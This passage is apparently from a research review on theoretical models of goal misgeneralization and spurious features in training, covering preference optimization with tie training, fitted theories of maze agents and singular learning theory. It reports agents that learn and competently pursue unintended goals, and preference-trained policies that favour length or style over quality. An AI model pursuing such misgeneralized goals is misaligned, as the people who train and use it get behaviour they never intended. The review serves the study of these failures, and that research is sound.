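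Optimal-control theories of training include a goal and a sequence of decisions. Mignacco and Mori treat the learning rate, the order of examples and similar settings as controls, and calculate the schedule that gives the lowest error at the end of training. But the goal belongs to whoever trains the student, and the student is still a network that maps inputs to outputs.

Mignacco and Mori's curriculum example separates relevant inputs, which determine the label, from irrelevant ones. This alone gives the student no wrong rule that works in training, because an irrelevant input is just noise unless it correlates with the label. They note that their equations can include unequal groups and clusters that overlap with the teacher, so one could calculate the order of examples that best prevents reliance on a spurious feature. Optimal control is therefore more useful for finding remedies for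 goal misgeneralization than for modeling it.

The following table compares the main candidates.

| Model | Ambiguity | Wrong rule | Retained ability | Directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift in an unexplored direction | Yes | Only by default | No | No |
| Two groups with different teachers | No | For the minority | Limited | No |
| Linear student with a spurious group, early | Nearly | Yes | No | No |
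| The same student, late | Nearly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| XOR network with separate neurons | Nearly | For a time | For a time | No |
| RL perceptron | No | No | Not applicable | In part |
| Transfer learning with several heads | No | No | Yes | No |

### A low-dimensional theory fitted to agents

Brown and Young instead started with trained agents and looked for a few numbers that would predict their choices. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. If two objects' values differ by D, the agent chooses the higher-valued one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)).

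Training on a target raises the values of its features until the target's total value reaches a fixed level. Each feature's salience determines its share of the increase. In the simplest version of the model, where features do not affect each other, the share is proportional to the square of the salience.

Suppose that shape has a salience of 2, colour has a salience of 1, all values start at zero and the fixed level is 10. Training on a red cross gives 8 to "cross" and 2 to "red". A red diamond then starts with a value of 2 because it is red, and further training on it adds the missing 8, with 6.4 going to "diamond" and 1.6 to "red". This raises "red" to 3.6, while "cross" stays at 8. The agent now reliably collects red diamonds. But given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, it picks the cross 83% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only diamonds.

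The example reproduces two effects that Brown and Young observed. Old values persist, and a feature that the two targets share slows the growth of new values. Brown and Young compare the second effect to gradient starvation. Geometrically, each stage projects the agent's feature values onto the plane where the current target has the required value.

The ten feature values play the role of order parameters, but Brown and Young obtained them by fitting 57 constants, shared by all agents, to observed choices rather than deriving them from a network's weights. Constants fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the choices of agents with two, so the fit is good enough to be useful. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order accounts for little of the variation. All agents used the same architecture and training algorithm.

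This is the closest existing theory to a solvable model of goals, but it takes navigation as given and predicts only which object the agent goes to. That may be enough to predict which goal an agent will pursue, and the theory suggests that choosing a goal and choosing a spurious feature follow similar mathematics.

### The case that goals add nothing

Langosco and colleagues compared goal misgeneralization to the use of unreliable features in supervised learning. A sceptic would say the two are the same. The CoinRun agent is a network that turns images into button presses. In training, moving right and moving towards the coin required the same presses, and the network relied on whichever was easier to learn, as a classifier does when it uses grass to recognize cows.

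The experiments give this view a good deal of support. Goal misgeneralization fades as counterexamples become more common, just as reliance on spurious features does. In one of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed this without anyone having to change the reward or look for a goal inside the network. Yang and colleagues built their analysis of tool use on the group framework from research on spurious correlations.

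The critic in CoinRun is an especially clear case of regression with a spurious feature. It predicts a number from an image, and it relied on the wall because the wall predicted the reward in training. The solvable models therefore apply to it in principle, without reference to goals. Log-linear policies, which choose among responses by a weighted sum of features, extend the same analysis to language models.

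Directedness also adds little to the explanation of why an agent learned the wrong rule. Which feature the agent learns depends on the feature's salience, the share of exceptions and the length of training, all of which the solvable models include.

### The case that goals change the remedies

The opposing argument is that the two failures have different consequences and so need different treatment. For example, a classifier with a broken feature usually does harm only through its errors, while an agent can use its skills to reach states that a clumsy agent would never reach. Shah and colleagues tested another team's agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could observe its losses and acting at random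 would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Improving a model's general ability is therefore a doubtful remedy. A more capable model is normally safer when the problem is ordinary errors, but if its goal is wrong, greater ability may increase the damage. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the agent formed the spurious habit only for the tool it had learned to use well.

Agents also change their own data. In another gridworld of Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and it took a long time to learn to chop less. The agent's own progress shifted its inputs, and reweighting the early data could not have prevented this, because trees were rarely scarce in that data. None of the solvable models discussed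 here can represent such a shift, since their students have no effect on their inputs.

One remedy for agents is to control which levels they train on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents against an adversary that searches for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps supplying such levels. They proved that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, however the distribution over the available levels shifts.

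In practice, the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version worked in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it used an exact calculation of the best return, and such a calculation is rarely available. With estimated regret, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. If no distinguishing level appeared in training, success depended on whether the adversary could create one.

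Training for the worst-case regret is related to known methods for spurious features, which give more weight to examples with high loss. But high loss and high regret differ when some situations are hopeless. A level that nobody can solve gives a low return and no regret, so an adversary that looks for low returns would waste training on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when such levels exist, training for the worst-case return can still produce goal misgeneralization, unlike training for the worst-case regret. Being able to generate new levels is a further advantage over having a fixed collection of photographs.

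A model that takes a sequence of actions can also make errors that its final score does not reveal. To remove the spurious searches, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. With this penalty, searches on mathematics problems fell to at most 0.3% with or without the cue, and overall accuracy did not suffer. A classifier makes only one decision per input, so it has no intermediate step to supervise. The agent had learned a bad habit in how it answered questions, but it was still trying to answer them correctly, so calling this a wrong goal would stretch the term.

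The two cases are compatible because they concern different questions. The solvable models give a plausible account of why training favours the wrong rule, and the experiments on agents give no reason to think that goals need a separate explanation during training. An agent's actions change its situation, and this affects both how it later behaves under the wrong rule and which remedies work. A theory of these effects would need states that depend on earlier actions, and two goals that favour the same behaviour until deployment.

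## Spurious features in preference learning

Companies that train language models ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt, then adjust the model to favour the kind they chose. Chosen responses are often longer, more polite or more agreeable than rejected ones, and a model can learn these traits instead of learning to give better answers. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, calculated when this happens. They cite goal misgeneralization as a reason for concern and think a similar failure already occurs in preference training.

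Their theory keeps the number of features fixed while the number of comparisons grows, so calculus and linear algebra are enough to solve the model. It did not come from the physics groups, and it uses neither the replica method nor the proportional limit. They name Bombari and Mondelli's work on regression as the closest to their own.

### Direct preference optimization

The theory describes each response y to a prompt x by a fixed list of features φ(x, y). A response's true value depends on its core features but not on its spurious ones. A log-linear policy chooses a response with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where θ contains one weight per feature. If the weighted sum θ·φ(x, y) is 1 higher for one response than for another, the policy is e (about 2.7) times as likely to choose it.

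Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from a reference policy with weights θ_ref, usually the model before preference training. Let θ̃ = θ − θ_ref be the change in the weights, and let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The margin of a pair is

z = β × θ̃·Δφ,

where β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a log-linear policy, this is logistic regression on feature differences. Training a separate reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the same problem with β = 1 and reference weights of zero.

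### The solution for small margins

The gradient of the loss is −β times the average of (1 − σ(z)) × Δφ. At the start of training every margin is zero, so the gradient is −(β/2)μ, where μ is the average of Δφ. If winners are longer on average, the weight on length grows from the first step.

To find where training ends, Moya and colleagues replace 1 − σ(z) by 1/2 − z/4. The error is below 0.02 as long as z lies between −1 and 1. If Σ is the matrix of average products of the feature differences (their second moment), the gradient becomes

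−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ̃,

which is zero at

θ̃ = (2/β)Σ⁻¹μ.

Linear regression gives the same weights when the target margin between every winner and its loser is exactly 2. The typical size of the margins at this solution is 2√(μ·Σ⁻¹μ), which does not contain β, so the approximation is good for any β when the features predict the winner only weakly. In simulations with larger margins, the formula underestimated the spurious weights, and correcting for the curvature of the logistic loss restored the agreement.

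### Mean difference and leakage

Suppose there is one core feature, helpfulness, and one spurious feature, length. Scale both so that their differences have a mean square of 1, and let r be the average product of the two differences. The solution is then

core weight = (2/β) × (μ_c − rμ_s)/(1 − r²),
spurious weight = (2/β) × (μ_s − rμ_c)/(1 − r²).

The table gives the weights for β = 1 and a mean difference in helpfulness of μ_c = 0.2.

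| Mean difference in length (μ_s) | Correlation with helpfulness (r) | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

The top row shows the effect of a mean spurious difference alone. Winners are longer on average, so the policy favours length. In the next row, winners and losers are equally long on average, but the policy still gives length a weight because length correlates with helpfulness. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. When the correlation is positive, the leaked weight is negative, because subtracting some length makes the margins more uniform.

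The paper's Theorem 4.1 states that if the mean spurious difference or the correlation is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. This matches the two-feature formula, where the spurious weight is zero only if μ_s equals r × μ_c exactly, as in the bottom row.

### When the two effects cancel

The bottom row looks like a coincidence, but it describes annotators who ignore length. Let D be the feature difference between two responses before anyone has chosen a winner, and let D_c be its core part. Suppose an annotator picks the first response with probability σ(w·D_c), so that only core features matter. The winner-minus-loser difference is D with this probability and −D otherwise. Its average is

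μ = average of (2σ(w·D_c) − 1) × D ≈ ½Σ(w, 0),

where (w, 0) has the weights w on the core features and zero on the spurious ones. Substituting this into the solution gives θ̃ = (w, 0)/β. Winners are longer only because helpful responses tend to be longer, and leakage cancels this difference exactly. With unlimited data, the full logistic loss gives the same answer even for large margins, because the policy can represent the annotator's rule.

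The theorem is correct, but its exception covers a natural version of the paper's assumption that changing only spurious features leaves human preferences unchanged. One simulation used annotators who fit this version. The spurious weights overshot the predicted value and then drifted downward over 15,000 training steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to margins that had grown too large for the approximation, but weights still shrinking toward zero would also produce it.

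Lasting reliance on a spurious feature therefore needs a further cause. Annotators may reward length itself. The policy may also measure length precisely and helpfulness only roughly, as in the earlier regression example with a noisy core feature. A penalty on the weights can also produce this reliance, as in the ridge example. Finally, a short training run can end before the two effects cancel.

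### Why more data of the same kind does not help

When one of these causes is present, collecting more pairs from the same source only improves the estimates of μ and Σ. The student approaches the solution for unlimited data, which has a nonzero spurious weight. In the third row of the table, the average margin in training is 0.33 × 0.2 + 0.13 × 0.15, or about 0.087. If the losing responses are longer by the same amount in deployment, the average margin falls to 0.047, even with unlimited training data from the same source.

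Theorem 5.3 generalizes the argument by splitting the gap between the trained policy and the best weights for the deployment distribution into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training pairs, apart from a small part caused by the penalty on the weights. The shift term does not depend on n. In simulations with 200 to 50,000 pairs, the gap levelled off as predicted.

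However, the shift term measures more than harm. It can be positive even for a policy that ignores length, because the best weights for deployment may exploit the reversed correlation.

### Ties as a penalty on spurious weights

The proposed remedy, tie training, adds pairs of responses with equal true value to the data and labels either one the winner at random. The loss function stays the same. If the policy has a margin of m on a tie, its average loss over the two possible labels is

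½[−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)] ≈ log 2 + m²/8,

which is lowest at m = 0. For m = 2, a label that agrees with the policy pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.12, and a label that disagrees pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. Random labels therefore move the policy towards indifference.

In an ideal tie, the core features are equal, so the margin depends only on the spurious weights. Because the labels are random, the feature differences average to zero and ties add nothing to μ. Ties add to Σ only in the block for spurious features. Since Σ sets the curvature of the loss (how steeply it rises as the weights move away from their best values), ties add curvature only along spurious directions.

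In the two-feature example, let α be the share of ordinary pairs and σ² the mean square of the length differences in the ties. Training with ties then gives the same weights as ordinary training with a ridge penalty of σ²(1 − α)/α on the length weight alone. With 25% ties and σ² = 5, the spurious weight in the third row falls from 0.13 to 0.04. The core weight rises from 0.33 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 that a policy without access to length would learn. A standard ridge penalty would also shrink the core weight directly.

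Moya and colleagues proved that when the spurious features have equal variance, scaled to 1, the remaining spurious weight is at most α/(α + (1 − α)σ²) of the original. In the example, this bound is 37.5% and the actual value is 31%. Simulations with five core and five spurious features matched the formula.

The guarantee is weaker for several spurious features, since it requires an additional stability assumption and bounds only their combined contribution. Suppose winners are slightly longer and slightly better formatted, with a mean difference of 0.1 in each feature. The two features have a correlation of 0.8, and neither correlates with helpfulness. For β = 1, each feature gets a weight of 0.11. Adding many ties that differ only in length drives the length weight to zero but raises the formatting weight to 0.20. The combined contribution falls slightly, but a reversal that affects only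 formatting now does more harm. Ties should therefore differ in many ways at once.

### Experiments with neural networks and Llama

To test the theory outside the log-linear model, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on a random nonlinear mixture of core and spurious features. When it was trained only on ordinary pairs, its accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed near 25% from 2,000 to 128,000 training pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly relying on the spurious features. When ties made up 25% of the pairs, this accuracy reached about 70% on the larger datasets, and accuracy on the training distribution did not fall. With few pairs, ties made little difference.

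The spurious features in this data predict quality unusually well. According to the listed settings, each of the ten core features has noise of scale 1.0, while one extra spurious feature is six times as sensitive to quality and has noise of only 0.15. Even the average of all ten core features predicts quality less precisely than this one feature. A model trained on such data is expected to keep relying on the spurious feature, so the flat accuracy curve confirms the theory but does not show how common the problem is.

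The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had to recommend one of two fictional hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined a hotel's value. Seven spurious fields, such as building age and lobby size, correlated closely with that value in training. In the tied pairs, the two hotels had nearly equal value, but one had the best possible spurious fields and the other had the worst.

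| Spurious fields in the test | Accuracy with ordinary pairs only | Accuracy with 30% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Unrelated to value | 74% | 83% |
| Correlation reversed | 64% | 87% |

Ties that differed little in the spurious fields raised accuracy under reversal to only 77%, so the improvement did not come from more data alone.

With ties, the model did better on reversed fields than on unrelated ones, probably because reversed fields still vary with the hotel's value. A small remaining spurious weight then makes every margin smaller without changing its sign. Unrelated fields can differ greatly between two hotels of similar value, so the same small weight can change the model's choice.

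### Selecting ties

Some ties are much more useful than others, since a tie on which the policy is already indifferent teaches it nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculated the effect of adding a single tie to the training data of a log-linear policy. They measured reliance by the mean square of the spurious part of θ̃·Δφ. To first order, a tie with margin m reduces this quantity by

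(β/2N) × tanh(m/2) × a,

where N is the number of ordinary pairs. The alignment a describes whether the tie's push lowers overall reliance once the core weights have readjusted. It can have the opposite sign to m, in which case the tie makes the reliance worse.

Computing *a* requires the curvature of the loss and knowledge of the spurious features. The margin *m* takes much less computation, because it only requires running the trained policy and the reference on both responses. If the feature differences in the ties are Gaussian, with a covariance proportional to the spurious block of Σ, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to *m* × tanh(*m*/2). A tie with a margin of 2 then has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.2. This justifies keeping the ties with the largest absolute margins.

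In log-linear simulations, the formula correctly predicted the direction of a single tie's effect in 99.8% of cases, and 100 ties chosen by margin worked as well as about 300 random ones. Moya, Matlia and colleagues also tested the rule on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In a new version of the hotel task, accuracy under reversal was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by margin and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, they inserted emojis into safe and unsafe responses from an existing dataset, usually putting more in the safe ones. Accuracy under reversal was 68.4% with ties chosen by margin and 59.3% with random ones.

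Selecting ties with large margins risks choosing pairs that are not ties, because the margin can also be large when one response really is better. The experiments could not reveal this risk because their ties came from changing only spurious fields or removing emojis, which made such mistakes unlikely. If people judge which pairs are equal, the rule could select the pairs they misjudged.

### How far the assumptions hold

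The effect of tie training depends on who decides that two responses are equal. Suppose a judge overrates confident language and so calls a good plain answer and a weaker confident one equal. Training on this pair teaches the policy to be indifferent between them, and so to make the same trade-off as the judge. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the ICML paper, a reader raised the case of a judge who can assess only how good a response looks after careful inspection. The respondent conceded that ties cannot make a policy better than that standard, though they can still reduce its reliance on what looks good at a glance.

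The theory also assumes that training changes only the weights on fixed features. A language model can change the features themselves, and its margins need not stay small. The network and Llama experiments suggest that the main effects persist, but both used data built to contain a strong spurious correlation, and the Llama model has only about a billion parameters. Neither paper tests whether ties reduce flattery or excessive length in a model trained on natural preference data.

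*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) provides independent evidence for the effect of mean differences. Its winners were reference answers, and its losers were a model's own answers to the same questions. A judge model found that about two thirds of the losers were factually correct and differed from the winners only in style. Ordinary DPO on these pairs did not improve the model's accuracy. Accuracy did improve when Yamamoto and Kawahara reversed the labels of the style-only pairs and weighted them so that the average style difference cancelled. For example, with two pairs that differ factually and three that do not, each reversed pair has a weight of 2/3. They proved the cancellation only for the start of training, whereas ties keep acting on any spurious weight that develops later. Their experiment also measured only factual recall and did not test how the model behaves when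 a correlation reverses.

### Which tests for goal misgeneralization the model passes

The preference model clearly passes the separation test, one of the five from the previous section, because a policy that favours helpfulness and one that favours length choose differently once the two features are no longer correlated. It nearly passes the ambiguity test, since the two policies agree on most training pairs when the correlation is strong. It falls short because the solution is unique as long as Σ is invertible.

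Whether the policy follows a wrong rule depends on the cause of the spurious weight. If annotators themselves reward length, a policy that favours length matches its training signal, and Langosco and colleagues would class this as reward misspecification. If annotators judge only quality and the policy measures quality well, the spurious weight disappears with enough data and training. Goal misgeneralization fits the cases in between, where the labels reflect quality but a spurious feature is easier for the policy to measure or training stops too early. The neural network followed the wrong rule, with 25% accuracy under reversal, while Llama mostly did not, with 64%.

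The evidence for retained ability is reasonable. Without ties, Llama still chose the better hotel 74% of the time when the spurious fields were useless, so it had learned something about price, distance and rating. A stricter test would take the policy that relies on spurious features and measure how much further training it needs to stop relying on them.

The model fails the test of directedness because the theory reduces each response to one list of features, even if the response contains a plan with many steps, and because the policy's choice does not affect the next prompt.

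## Why this research speaks of fairness and robustness and seldom of goals

Moya and colleagues cite goal misgeneralization as a reason to study preference training. The two main papers on the teacher-mixture model discuss fairness and robustness and never cite goal misgeneralization, although their student models also learn rules that fail when a correlation no longer holds.

### What the two papers name and cite

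Sarao Mannelli and colleagues begin their paper by citing books such as *Algorithms of Oppression* and *Automating Inequality* for the claim that machine-learning systems repeat society's biases. About half of their 59 references concern bias or fairness, and none concerns goal misgeneralization. The closest is a report by Laura Weidinger and others on the risks of language models, which they cite for differences in failure rates between groups. For future work, they suggest studying deeper networks, proxy variables and more than two labels, but not agents.

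Jain and colleagues also open with fairness, then add robustness, by which they mean resistance to spurious features. In their model, the two topics differ only in the parameter values. About a quarter of the 43 references in the main text concern fairness, about another quarter concern spurious features or shortcuts, and none concerns goal misgeneralization.

Timing explains little of why this research seldom mentions goals. The two main papers on goal misgeneralization appeared in 2022. The first version of the teacher-mixture paper, then called *Unfair geometries*, dates from the same year and may have been too early to discuss them. But the later version cites a book from 2023, and Jain and colleagues published in 2024, so both could have done so.

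Two papers are a very small sample, and they share an author, Sarao Mannelli. Other titles, such as *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, suggest the same pattern, but a title does not show what a paper cites. The pattern is well documented for the teacher-mixture papers and only plausible for the rest of the field. Neither team explains why it chose these terms, so any account of their reasons is partly inference.

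### Fairness had measures that a formula could target

The best-supported explanation is that fairness research uses quantities that can be derived directly from a solvable model. The replica equations give the probability of each prediction for each true label in each group. Nearly every common fairness measure can be calculated from these probabilities and the share of positive labels.

Most of the fairness criteria that Sarao Mannelli and colleagues considered came from work that other researchers published between 2012 and 2017. Jain and colleagues also took their fairness measure, equal accuracy across groups, from a survey of fairness in criminal justice.

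Suitable data, such as the CelebA photographs, also existed, and researchers who used it adopted the norms of fairness research. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues cite ethical concerns as their reason for not grouping the photographs by gender or age, though the lipstick attribute they use is a fairly obvious proxy for gender.

Researchers had no equally convenient way to study goal misgeneralization. The test by Langosco and colleagues is feasible only in small environments and requires a record of actions, which labelled photographs do not contain.

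The researchers used existing measures, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues say they chose disparate impact partly because it is simple. It is reasonable to infer, though not documented, that the availability of such measures drew the researchers to the topic.

### A classifier without goals

A linear classifier has no goals in the usual sense, so a theorist who wrote about its goals would have to justify the word. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) addresses the common objection that software cannot have goals. He accepts it for calculators and compilers but finds it less convincing for AI agents, whose behaviour is often easier to predict by asking what they are trying to do. The objection also holds for the students in the teacher-mixture model. A classifier does not affect the inputs it receives, whereas even a thermostat, which Levine places at the low end of a scale of agency, changes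 the temperature it will measure next.

This explanation is an inference, and it is incomplete. Moya and colleagues study log-linear policies, which are about as simple as linear classifiers, yet they mention goal misgeneralization. Their intended application is different: preference training, which companies use on language models that the public talks to. The application may therefore influence the framing more than the mathematics does.

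Alignment researchers, meanwhile, mostly studied systems that solvable models did not describe. Langosco and colleagues worked with video games. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main alignment methods of recent years, and nearly all of them, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, are ways to train large language models. It is not documented whether this choice of systems kept alignment researchers from reading about perceptrons.

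Theorists themselves place their work far from the study of a model's goals. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare the study of neural networks to three sciences. Their own field, which they call learning mechanics, corresponds to physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal parts of a trained network and what they do, corresponds to biology. The study of a model's goals, capabilities and personality corresponds to psychology, the level farthest from learning mechanics. They also concede that the systems theorists understand today are primitive compared with large language models, and that closing the gap will take considerable time.

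### Funders, collaborators and meetings

Wellcome and the Gatsby Charitable Foundation funded both teacher-mixture papers. Jain did his work as an intern at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. The co-authors from industry worked at Google Research and a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. By contrast, four of the eight authors of *You Are What You Eat* belong to Timaeus, an organization that applies mathematical theories of learning to AI safety.

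According to Simon and colleagues, physicists who study learning meet at places such as the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, the Aspen Center and the Les Houches summer school, whereas mechanistic interpretability is associated with the company Anthropic and with the AI safety and effective altruism communities, though university groups increasingly work on it too.

These affiliations are on record, but their influence is only inferred. They could explain why nobody suggested the alignment literature to the authors. They are a weaker explanation for the choice of fairness, since a neuroscience unit has no obvious reason to prefer that topic. A co-author at Google Research may have encouraged the choice in the first paper, but neither paper describes how the topic arose.

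The separation is also far from complete. Blake Bordelon helped calculate the error of kernel regression under covariate shift and also co-wrote the paper by Simon and colleagues. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts worked on both *You Are What You Eat* and the minimax-regret experiments, in which agents learned to pursue the wrong goal in mazes.

### A position paper that cites both literatures

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues come closest to connecting the two subjects. They argue that alignment methods work mostly by changing the training data, and that nobody understands well enough how the data determine what a network learns. Two networks can perform equally well in training but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently in new situations in ways that tests on familiar inputs cannot reveal.

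Their main tool is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings fit the data equally well. It differs from the teacher-student approach because it starts from the geometry of the loss around each solution. Suppose that training on n examples could lead to either of two solutions. Solution u is simple but slightly inaccurate, and solution v is accurate but complex. Let g be the amount by which the average loss of u exceeds that of v, and let k be the amount by which the complexity of v exceeds that of u. The theory measures complexity by a number called the local learning coefficient, which is lower for solutions in broad, flat regions of the loss. In Bayesian inference, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is then approximately

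k × log n − g × n.

The second term eventually dominates, so the accurate solution always becomes more probable with enough data. But u is more probable while n/log n is below k/g. For k = 5 and g = 0.01, the switch happens at about 4,200 examples. If u is only a tenth as inaccurate, with g = 0.001, it happens at about 54,500.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise the worrying possibility that training may end at a simpler rule that fits the data slightly less well, even if the intended behaviour is the unique best fit. The calculation supports this, and the results on spurious features suggest something similar. A spurious rule that fails on very few training examples has a small g, so it can remain the preferred solution for a long time, much as rare exceptions delay the core rule in the XOR network of LaBonte and Muthukumar.

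Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, however, and the formula does not show whether the simple solution is the harmful one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which small transformers moved towards a simple solution before a complex one, as the theory suggests. There, the simple solution generalized, while the complex one had memorized the training tasks. A preference for simplicity leads to misalignment only if the unintended rule is simpler than the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think this is likely for human values, which contain many exceptions and fine distinctions, but they do not measure it.

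They do use solvable models as evidence, citing work on deep linear networks by Andrew Saxe and others, and an earlier paper on kernel regression by Canatar and colleagues, to show that networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. They do not cite the teacher-mixture papers. They mention goal misgeneralization when discussing reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions change the data it learns from. They treat this as a further challenge, so they do not model it.

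### Interpretability as the common ground

Most other work connecting the physics of learning to AI safety has concerned interpretability. Simon and colleagues give scientific curiosity, practical benefit and safety as reasons to want a theory of deep learning. On safety, they argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. They propose using theory mainly to give interpretability a firmer basis. For example, interpretability researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity, and a theory could show when this is true.

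Simon and colleagues also list ten open research directions but don't mention distribution shift or spurious features in any of them. The closest is whether networks minimize some measure of complexity, since an answer would help explain simplicity bias. Another is to develop solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning that might extend to reinforcement learning. A theory of goals would probably need such models.

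Meetings have had a similar emphasis. In April 2026, PrincInt, an organization that promotes interdisciplinary collaboration on AI safety, held its second workshop on statistical physics and AI safety, with interpretability as the research agenda. Simon presented learning mechanics, and Bordelon and Pehlevan, who co-wrote the kernel calculation on covariate shift, spoke about scaling laws and related limits. Some talks addressed safety problems directly. One used a model from the physics of disordered magnets to predict how the success of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) grows with the number of attempts. Another described a way to detect unusual internal states in a language model. No talk seems to have focused mainly on distribution shift or goal misgeneralization.

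The workshop also provides some direct evidence that the communities are separate. Its organizer found that many participants knew only part of AI safety and had missed important work from small organizations and independent researchers. This makes it more plausible that theorists overlook goal misgeneralization because they have not come across it, though it does not establish that this explains the omission in any particular paper.

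Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians gives goals more attention, with a section on how to define an agent's goals and beliefs and recover them from its behaviour. In a footnote, Levine cites the experiments of Langosco and colleagues and calls for a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function (the goal its choices appear to serve) from how it was trained. This is the clearest request so far for what a solvable model of goal misgeneralization would provide. Brown and Young's fitted theory of mazes is a small step towards such a theory.

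### The case for the alignment framing

Fairness measures can miss the failure that concerns alignment researchers. In Jain and colleagues' example with widely separated groups, a student that labels every input by its group is equally accurate on both groups, so its disparate impact is 1, the ideal value. If the correlation between group and label reverses, the student's accuracy falls from about 90% to about 10% on both groups, but its disparate impact is still 1.

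Some fairness measures are more informative. This student violates equal opportunity, for example, because it always gives people with positive labels a positive prediction in one group and never does in the other. But a theorist studying unintended rules would probably also calculate the accuracy after a reversal and the amount of retraining needed to repair the student. Both quantities are directly relevant to goal misgeneralization, and the order parameters already provide most of the information needed to compute them.

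The framing also affects who reads the results. Upweighting rare counterexamples can fail in networks large enough to fit all their training data, which matters to anyone who hopes to prevent goal misgeneralization this way. But that result is presented as one about worst-group error, so a researcher searching for work on goals could easily miss it. A few citations between the two literatures would help and take almost no effort.

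### The case that it would overclaim

We often cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system has a wrong goal or a wrong belief. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a harmless goal that sets a pizza down on a highway because its map wrongly marks the highway as the destination. A student that labels photographs by their backgrounds produces the same outputs whether we say it aims to name the background, or aims to name the object and treats the background as evidence.

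Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that shows what an observer needs to separate an agent's goal from its model of the world. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. Treatment A can work only if a hidden condition is present, and treatment B only if it is absent. The experimenter sets the probability of the condition and tells the agent that probability. If the agent switches from B to A when the probability passes 25%, it must expect A to be three times as effective as B where each can work, because 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. The theorem extends this method to recover a causal model of everything that affects the agent's success, but the observer must already know the agent's goal. If both the goal and the model are unknown, many combinations fit the same behaviour, and observation cannot settle which is right without further assumptions.

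The calculation therefore does not support describing a linear student as having goals. Such a description might also lead readers to mistake the result for evidence about agents.

Some of this research would lose something if it were described in terms of goals. When a drug trial includes few women and the resulting rule misjudges their doses, those women are harmed whether or not anything pursued a goal.

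The arguments for the alignment framing are mostly reasons to cite the alignment literature and report additional quantities, and the arguments against it are about the word "goal". Theorists who study spurious features could therefore describe their subject as the choice between rules that agree in training, and mention goal misgeneralization as a related failure in agents. Moya and colleagues do roughly this, since their proofs are only about the weights a policy places on its features.
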